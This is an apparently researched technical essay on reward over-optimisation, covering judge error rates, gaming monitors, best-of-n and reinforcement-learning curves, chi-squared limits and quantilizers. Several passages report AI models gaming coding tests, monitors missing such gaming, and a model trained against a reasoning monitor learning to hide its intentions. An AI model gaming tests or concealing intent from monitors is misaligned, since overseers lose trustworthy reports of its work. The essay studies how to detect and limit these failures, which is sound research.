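On hard tasks, then, most of the accepted work could be wrong, even with the better criteria. Retries make this worse. If an agent makes ten attempts at a task it can't do, and the judge's errors are independent, at least one attempt will pass 85% of the time at the higher error rate and 71% of the time at the lower one. Training against the judge would probably be worse still, because it rewards work that the judge wrongly passes and so makes such work more common. A false-pass rate measured before optimisation is therefore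 not a reliable estimate of the rate afterwards.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent judges that each pass 11.5% of wrong work would both pass only 1.3% of it. But if 5% of wrong work fools every judge, adding judges can't reduce the share of wrong work that passes below 5%, and an optimiser that learns to produce that kind of work can raise the share much higher. Judges built on similar language models seem likely to share such weaknesses. Requiring all judges to agree also means rejecting more correct work. Three independent judges that each reject 10% of correct work would together reject 27%. Combining different kinds of check, such as software tests and a programmer's review, is probably better than adding more judges of the same kind.

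A monitor that looks specifically for gaming may do better than a general judge, but it misses many cases on complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the records of successful gaming. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench tasks, but on SWE-bench tasks the weaker monitor caught 42–50% and the stronger one 57–65%. Some of the missed cases came with a plausible technical excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older software.

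If a model games 54% of tasks and a monitor catches 65% of those cases, gamed work still gets through on 19% of tasks. Allowing GPT-5 to report faulty tasks reduced its gaming to 9% without any monitor. It therefore seems wise to first reduce the opportunity and incentive to game, then use monitors to catch what remains.

Training a model on the monitor's verdict, to discourage gaming, makes that verdict part of the proxy. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which monitoring a model's written reasoning caught far more gaming than monitoring its actions alone, but training against the monitor taught the model to hide its intentions. At least one check should therefore stay out of the training.

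A team can make such a check by adding some impossible tasks. The company with the billing software, for example, could include a few faults whose tests contradict the written instructions. Any pass means the agent has gamed the tests or misread the instructions. If the agent passes none of 100 such tasks, its pass rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3%. The team would have to repeat the check with new tasks after each round of training, since gpt-oss-20b also started at 3%.

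## How far a proxy can be pushed before the goal suffers

A proxy can pass all the earlier checks and still be safe only up to a certain level of optimisation pressure. Often V rises with pressure, peaks and then falls. Finding the peak requires measuring V at several levels of pressure or predicting the curve from something easier to measure.

### Measuring the curve

For best-of-n, one batch of answers is enough to draw the whole curve. Suppose we have N answers to a question, and know both U and V for each. We could draw n of them at random, note the V of the top scorer, and repeat. In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI describes a better method, which considers every possible group of n answers at once. If rank 1 is the lowest proxy score, the answer with rank i wins in a share

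$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

of the groups. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top scorer wins three of them, the next wins two, the next wins one and the last wins none. The estimate is the average of the four values of V, weighted by these wins. The same four measurements also give the estimates for n = 3 and n = 4.

Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the baseline, by the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so a team has to save copies of the model during training and measure V and the KL divergence for each.

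In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before V began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that point, so it suits only light optimisation, but that can be enough. With WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

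### The gold-reward experiment

Drawing such curves takes a huge number of human judgements of V. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model's scores in place of human judgements. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They could check the gold score at any point while optimising each proxy.

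The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted its gain over the baseline well:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

A larger α makes V rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the baseline, where its slope is infinite.

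We can use the best-of-n formula to work out how much it matters to stop in the right place. V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its baseline at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in V, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
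| 60,000 | 10.0 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 12.7 | 0% |

The curve is so flat near its peak that choosing four times too many or too few candidates loses only about 5% of the gain. This makes the exact peak very hard to find. If the peak gain is half a standard deviation of V, we would need to measure V for roughly 40,000 answers at each setting to tell n = 64 from n = 256 reliably. But there is little reason to look for the exact peak, because a team that stops at n = 16 gets nearly all of the benefit with a quarter of the computation that n = 64 needs.

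Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't help, but four times as much new data did. Optimising a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion gave a smaller gain, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

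Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve V and to over-optimise. A distance that is safe for one method therefore isn't a safe limit for the other. (A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on V as stopping early.)

The gold reward is itself only a proxy for what people want. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "a sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and out of 30,000 it was a pothole, with 0.55. So the gold score can fall and recover on a single question even if the average curve is smooth. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which is hard to defend. The experiment measured how far small reward models depart from a larger one, but not how far either departs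 from human judgement.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't make V fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The model being trained with it apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

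### Does V always have a single peak?

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (2025) notes that earlier theory related the proxy score to KL divergence but gave no guarantee about V when the proxy was wrong. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a theorem that V's average changes direction at most once as n grows. The average can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "inevitable", and Wang and colleagues repeat the word in their survey, but it is too strong because V may never fall, as Wahi also points out.

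Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative V, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose we sort answers by proxy score. Those in the bottom half are worth 0, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are worth 1, those between the 99th and 99.99th exploit a flaw in the proxy and are worth 0, and the few above that are worth 1. Under best-of-n, V's average rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 at n = 450 and then climbs to nearly 1 by n = 100,000. In general, V's average can't change direction more often as n grows than V does as the proxy score rises. The theorem therefore holds if V rises with the proxy score up to some percentile and falls beyond it, which may be a common pattern.

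Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, is still useful in that case. A team measures V once for a sample of answers and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. It then looks for the n at which

$$\int_0^1 V(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which V's average changes as n increases, so it is zero at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. When V rose and then fell, they could find the peak. When optimising the proxy lowered V from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

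The sample must include enough answers with very high proxy scores. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains about one from the top 0.1%, which is too few to reliably locate a peak near n = 1,000. Measuring V mostly among the top scorers is better, as it is for rare disastrous errors.

### How the limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for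 M itself. These results are strong evidence of diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

Their theory gives a limit on the gain in V for any way of using the comparisons:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of V, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The K part would apply even to a perfect proxy, because a policy close to the baseline can't pick much better answers. The M part applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and there is no information for choosing among the rest.

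Once K is well above log(pM), more optimisation pressure can't add much, so the permitted KL divergence should grow like log M. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons would justify about doubling the number of candidates. This rule doesn't give a starting point, because p is unknown and the experiments mainly tested the height of the peak, not its location.

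In this theory, V levels off as optimisation increases instead of falling. If the proxy were always the best estimate of V given the comparisons, optimising it harder would never reduce V on average, for the same reason that shrinkage removes selection bias. But a trained reward model can give high scores to answers unlike any in its data, so part of the decline is probably avoidable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore proposes a pessimistic correction for best-of-n that leaves the reward model unchanged.

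Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect by assuming that each round follows the same curve as the first. Ten rounds would then give ten times the peak gain of one round, which is hard to believe, and they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Wang and colleagues report that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

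### Declines that begin early

OpenAI's figure of 10 nats doesn't hold in general. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell almost at once.

| Training step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

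The set of 84 questions is small, but by the end of training the model had also lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL figures may look misleadingly small because training software often reports the divergence per token (a word or part of a word). Over a 300-token answer, 0.0073 per token would add up to about 2.2 nats. Two KL limits can be compared directly only if both are measured per token or both per answer.

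*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward included separate points for searching a lot, giving citations that looked well supported and using the right format. At first, the reward and the agent's true accuracy rose together. Later, the reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A rise in true accuracy early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the proxy will keep working.

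Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The models' performance deteriorated in much the same way, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor substitute for measuring V during optimisation when we want to know how far a reward model can safely be pushed. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that equally accurate proxies were equally robust. But in work by Wang and colleagues, reward models that reason before they score did better than simpler ones in validation and often did worse once a policy was trained against them.

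### Over-optimisation in small simulated worlds

Karwowski and colleagues looked for rises and falls in worlds small enough to analyse exactly. Some were grids in which an agent moves towards an exit, including some with a safe path and some with a cliff that the agent might slip off. Others were branching trees of choices, or worlds with random rules and between 2 and 512 situations.

In each world they drew two random reward functions and used one as the true goal. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the true goal to unrelated to it. They optimised each proxy with two methods, at a range of pressures. They rescaled V so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and measured how far V fell from its highest point to its value at full pressure.

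V dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, full optimisation did at least as well as any weaker pressure tested. The 19.3% depends on the worlds and proxies chosen, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. When the proxy was closer to the true goal, V tended to peak later and drop less. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards had larger drops. The number of situations made little difference, so the effect may persist in larger worlds.

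### Why the path bends

The explanation is geometric:

1. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less.
2. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and sharp corners.
3. U and V are both weighted sums of the frequencies, so each has an arrow that points in the direction in which it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the two arrows.
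4. In the middle of the shape, the optimiser can follow U's arrow. If θ is less than 90°, V rises too.
5. When the path reaches a side, it has to bend and run along it, in whichever direction still raises U fastest. It may bend again at the next side.
6. V starts to fall if the path's new direction is more than 90° away from V's arrow.

Suppose the path now runs at an angle φ to U's arrow. U then rises at cos φ times its full rate. We know only that V's arrow is within θ of U's. In the worst case, the path is at an angle of φ + θ to V's arrow, and V falls if that angle exceeds 90°. This condition is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, which we can check without measuring V.

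Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first policy from which the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{\text{gain in }U}{\text{distance moved}}\;<\;\sin\theta\times\lVert U\rVert,$$

where ‖U‖ is the length of U's arrow, or the rate at which U rises when nothing is in the way. (Anyone who implements this should follow the formula and not the paper's pseudocode, which has the inequality reversed.)

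Let both arrows have a length of 1 and let θ be 30°, so the threshold is 0.50.

| Part of the path | Angle to U's arrow | U gained per unit moved | V gained, worst case | V gained, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any side | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Along the first side | 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Along the second side | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

Under the rule, optimisation stops at the second side. Because the shape has no dents, U's rate of gain can only fall along the path of steepest ascent, so there is no reason to wait for it to recover. As long as V's arrow is within θ of U's, the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case V of any on the path. But the rule does not account for the best case, in which V would have kept rising quickly.

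### What stopping early costs

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it was expensive.

| World | Average V lost | Median V lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Ordinary grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree of choices | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random rules | 10% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover the two optimisation methods, and the figures leave out 320 cases in which the calculation failed. The loss was negative in some cases, which suggests that it is measured against full optimisation and that stopping early sometimes did better. If so, the averages already include the benefit of preventing declines, and full optimisation still gave a higher V on average in every kind of world.

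Even when V would have dropped, the rule often lost more of V than it saved. A line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those cases implies that the savings matched the losses only when the drop was about a fifth of V's whole range, though individual cases varied widely around the line. The rule therefore makes sense when a decline in V would be intolerable, but not when the only aim is the best average result.

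They also suggest a less wasteful way to use the rule. When the team reaches the stopping point, it can pay to measure V, use the results to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and then continue. That way, it pays for expensive measurements only when the proxy is no longer precise enough to show which direction to optimise in. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the measurements can make θ as small as necessary, but they haven't tried it on a large system.

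### Estimating the angle

In the experiments, the researchers chose both rewards, so they could calculate θ exactly. In practice, a team would have to estimate θ from expert judgements of V, or from how the proxy was trained and how much data was used.

If we could make many small changes to a policy, spread evenly over all directions, the correlation between the resulting changes in U and V would equal cos θ. The threshold, sin θ, would then be √(1 − correlation²).

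| Correlation | θ | Stop when U's rate of gain falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 87% of its full rate |
| 0.90 | 26° | 44% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 31% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 14% |

The rule needs an upper limit for θ, not a best guess. If 50 such changes give a correlation of 0.9, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.84, so the team should use about 33° instead of 26° and stop at 54% of the full rate. Real changes are also unlikely to cover all directions evenly. If people already expected most of them to improve both U and V, the correlation will be too high and the estimate of θ too low.

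Overestimating θ only makes the optimiser stop sooner than necessary, but underestimating it removes the guarantee, and in the worst case V can fall as far as it would have without any rule. In the example with a true θ of 30°, a team that assumed 15° would set the threshold at 0.26. The optimiser would then continue along the second side, where U still gains 0.34 per unit but V could lose 0.17 per unit.

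The rule also requires the distance between policies, which a team can estimate by running them and counting what they do. This is feasible in a small world but would take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates in a large one. The KL divergence would be easier to estimate for a language model, but the proof doesn't cover using it instead. The list of possible actions must also be complete. If it omits editing the tests, for example, an estimate of θ from ordinary programming may be far too low for an agent that discovers it can edit them.

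## Staying close to behaviour that has been checked

A team has to try small changes in every direction to estimate the angle θ. Checking how well a proxy tracks the goal in the baseline's ordinary behaviour is usually much easier, because experts can assess a sample of that behaviour. This evidence becomes less relevant as optimised behaviour moves away from the baseline, and for some measures of distance we can calculate how quickly.

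### A definition based on the baseline

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, counts a proxy as reasonable, or r-correlated, if U and V have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that occur under the baseline. In the paper, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves V below its baseline value.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. Maximising −V would give a terrible result, but nobody would call −V a proxy for V. A policy can also fall short of the best possible V without hacking anything. In the short talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the baseline as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the proxy, or the behaviour that produced the data for learning it.

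In one of the Berkeley researchers' examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The true goal V is short journey times, and the proxy U is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But when the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while drivers stuck behind the self-driving cars waited indefinitely.

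This is the lenient standard of safety, so over-optimisation alone doesn't count as hacking.

### Deriving the guarantee

Let u and v be the standardised proxy and goal, which means that we subtract each one's baseline average and divide by its baseline standard deviation. We can then split u into a part that follows the goal and a remainder:

$$u=r\,v+e.$$

Under the baseline, e has mean zero and variance 1 − r², and is uncorrelated with v. An optimiser may raise u by raising v or by finding behaviour with a high e.

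How high e can get depends on how far the new behaviour π has moved from the baseline π₀. The chi-squared divergence measures this as

$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Since e averages zero under the baseline, its average under π is the sum of (π − π₀)·e. We can write each term as (π − π₀)/√π₀ multiplied by √π₀·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the square root of the first factor's sum of squares, which is χ², times the square root of the second's, which is 1 − r². So e can average at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and therefore

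$$\text{gain in }V\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{gain in }U-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains in baseline standard deviations. This is the main theorem of *Correlated Proxies*. It requires the baseline to do everything that π does at least occasionally, since otherwise χ² is infinite.

Splitting v instead of u gives a slightly sharper result. If g is the gain in U, the gain in V is at least

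$$r\,g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-g^2)}.$$

Suppose that r is 0.8 and U has risen by one standard deviation.

| χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The two versions always reach zero at the same point, so a team can use either one to decide whether the new behaviour is sure to beat the baseline.

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normally distributed, we can calculate what the theorem guarantees for each number of candidates. Here r should be the correlation among answers to the same question, because an optimiser can't raise U and V by choosing easier questions.

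| Candidates | χ² | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V at r = 0.8 | Smallest r that guarantees a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −1.26 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | −12.7 | 0.99 |

The theorem covers the worst goal that has the given correlation with the proxy, so a negative figure does not mean we should expect harm. If V and the errors were independent and normal, the gain in V would be 0.8 times the gain in U at every n. A correlation of 0.8 is enough on its own to justify choosing the best of 16, but not the best of 64.

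### A clean sample can give a false guarantee

The theorem uses the true correlation over everything the baseline does, including behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose that among ordinary outputs, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that one output in a million is an exploit, with a proxy score 1,000 points above average and an average true value. A sample of a few thousand outputs will almost certainly contain no exploits.

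If the optimised policy produces the exploit once in a thousand outputs, U rises by 1 and χ² is about 1. With r = 0.8, the formula guarantees that V has risen by at least 0.5, but V hasn't changed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the exploit doubles the variance of U, which reduces the true correlation to 0.57. With the correct figures, the formula guarantees only that V falls by no more than 0.21.

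A team can reduce this risk by scoring millions of baseline outputs and having experts check those with the most extreme scores, but this won't rule out even rarer exploits. Ordinary sampling error matters too, though less. If experts assess 200 outputs and find a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be 0.74 even without any exploits. The guarantee for a proxy gain of 1 would then vanish at a χ² of about 2.2 instead of 2.78.

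### Why chi-squared limits what KL doesn't

Suppose a policy makes an output a million times more likely than it was under the baseline. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's outputs, so each occurrence counts as about 14. χ² uses the average of the ratio itself, so each occurrence counts as a million. A policy that uses an extreme exploit very rarely can therefore have a small KL divergence and an enormous χ².

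The policies used to show why a KL limit can't cap a proxy with heavy-tailed errors are an example of this. Each raised U by 15 by using outputs whose errors exceed a cut-off.

| Cut-off | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 59,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 590,000 |

As the exploit gets more extreme, the KL divergence falls and χ² rises. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, U cannot rise by more than √χ² times its baseline standard deviation. In this example, any policy that gains 15 must have a χ² of at least 45. The argument fails if the errors are so heavy-tailed that U has no finite variance, because the correlation is then undefined.

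### Counting situations as well as actions

A chatbot that answers one question makes a single choice, so it is clear what to compare with the baseline. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a row can end up far from the baseline's behaviour, even if each decision is nearly the same as the one the baseline would make.

In an invented example, an insulin controller makes a mistake in 0.1% of its decisions, and any mistake takes the patient's glucose out of the healthy range permanently. A new controller makes the mistake in 1% of its decisions. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.014 per decision, but the share of time outside the healthy range rises from 9% to 50% if each step counts 1% less than the one before.

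To capture this, *Correlated Proxies* compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it goes through:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,E_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\right].$$

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The occupancies are the same coordinates that represent policies as points in the geometric explanation of over-optimisation. The average reward is the sum over all s and a of the occupancy times the reward, so the guarantee holds for agents if χ² compares occupancy measures. The Berkeley researchers also prove that, in general, almost no limit on the choices alone can give such a guarantee.

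Occupancy measures are harder to work with than the divergence between two models' choices, because nobody can directly compute how often each situation will arise. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the optimised policy's situations and actions from the baseline's. Its output estimates how many times more common each combination of situation and action has become, and they subtract a corresponding penalty from the proxy reward during training.

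### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the limits in several settings. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political consequences. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. The language-model setting uses a larger reward model as the true goal, as in the gold-reward experiment. The table gives the median V from five runs, and higher is better even when the numbers are negative.

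| Setting | Baseline | No limit | KL limit on choices | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Without a limit, V fell far below the baseline in all four settings. The χ² limit on occupancy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one. A KL limit on choices did almost as well for traffic but was useless for glucose.

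The evidence for occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for χ² over KL. When the researchers applied a KL limit to occupancy instead of choices, V reached −48.9 thousand in the glucose simulation, nearly as good as with χ². In the pandemic simulation, the best result of all, −10.24, came from a KL limit that counted only situations. For the language model, occupancy and choices amount to the same thing, and the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. (The researchers didn't train on the larger reward model because the language model could hack that one too.)

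For each kind of limit, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest V. A team that can't measure V couldn't choose the strength this way, but the theory suggests setting it to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The exact strength may also matter less for χ² limits on occupancy, which worked over a wider range of strengths than limits on choices did.

The medians can also hide bad runs. With a KL limit on situations alone, the median traffic result was −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6 thousand. Since V can't be above zero here, at least one run must have ended far below the baseline. Someone who needs a tolerable worst case should look at every run.

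### How this relates to the early-stopping rule

The theorem guarantees that V has risen if

$$\frac{\text{gain in }U}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

This looks a lot like the early-stopping rule, with √(1 − r²) in place of sin θ and √χ² as the distance moved. This distance gives more weight to changes in rare behaviour.

The main difference is that the early-stopping rule tests the next step, while the χ² condition tests the whole move from the baseline. Suppose V rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 60. The early-stopping rule is meant to stop at or before 70. The χ² condition may still hold at 60, because 60 is better than 50. If both used the same distance and angle, a path that passed the early-stopping test at every step would also pass the χ² test, because its total length is at least the direct distance from start to finish, but a path that passed the χ² test could still fail the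 early-stopping test at some step.

The χ² condition needs only a sample of existing behaviour, but it gives no guarantee for anything that the baseline never does.

### Choosing at random from the top

A much simpler way to stay close is to rank the baseline's options by U and choose at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 and called such a chooser a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked at the time, summarised the idea in *New paper* (2015).

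A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from the top 10%, so no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. If every option has a hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost can't rise by more than ten times either:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

In the earlier example, where one answer in a thousand contains a trick, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose an answer with the trick 1% of the time, compared with 63% when choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

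*Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, suggests best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. If U scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 averages 1.77. But best-of-16 can make an option up to 16 times as likely as it is under the baseline, compared with 10 times for quantilizing over the top 10%. Taylor proved that if we know only a limit on the baseline's expected cost, no other method gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

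How small q should be depends on the baseline's average cost. In the next table, V is U minus the hidden cost, and everything is in standard deviations of U.

| Fraction q | Average gain in U | Guaranteed V if baseline cost is 0.002 | If 0.02 | If 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.55 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.47 | 0.67 | −17.3 |

A careful baseline therefore justifies much stronger selection. With an average cost of 0.2, even the top 10% is too risky.

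The guarantee requires that the cost is never negative, so U may overrate options but never underrate them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if U can underrate an option by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 1 and q = 0.1, that is a loss of 9, far more than the gain from selecting. The paper also shows that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the baseline has any guarantee. If U can't overrate an option by more than a known amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying the baseline or maximising U, not anything in between.

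Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better every time. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recordings, which the theory doesn't allow for.

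### Repeated decisions and unsafe baselines

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If an agent chooses from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of ten actions could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing from the top 10% of whole sequences instead limits the factor to ten, but leaves very little selection at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions under an assumption about how the costs at different steps are related, and shows that computing the resulting policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

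Another worry is that an agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building an unrestricted maximiser. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if baseline plans hardly ever involve building one. If one baseline plan in a million does, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

That reasoning requires a baseline that somebody has checked. A language model is a natural choice today, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing one gains little for the extra sampling it requires, and that a bigger model would probably be more competitive. Choosing from the top 1% takes about a hundred samples per answer. The post also warns that sampling the actions of very capable agents is riskier than sampling those of ordinary people, and may include deceptive actions.

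Even before training on gameable tests, gpt-oss-20b gamed 3% of its coding tasks. If those solutions all scored in the top 10%, choosing from that 10% could produce a gamed solution 30% of the time.

### When a limit makes a flawed proxy useful

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more general argument for limits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises a proxy that its designers fixed in advance. They compare it with a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal, which is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. They define "catastrophe" as an average result below a threshold somewhere between the average result of that harmless policy and that of an agent that pursues a random goal with great skill.

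In their model, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least D/p bits of information about the true goal, where p is the highest average chance that the agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D increases as the threshold rises and as the results of a random goal get worse. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a random goal corresponds to 0.01 in their formula, and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so gathering that much information would take billions of comparisons. For a realistic coding agent, they informally estimate that the proxy would need millions or billions of terabytes.

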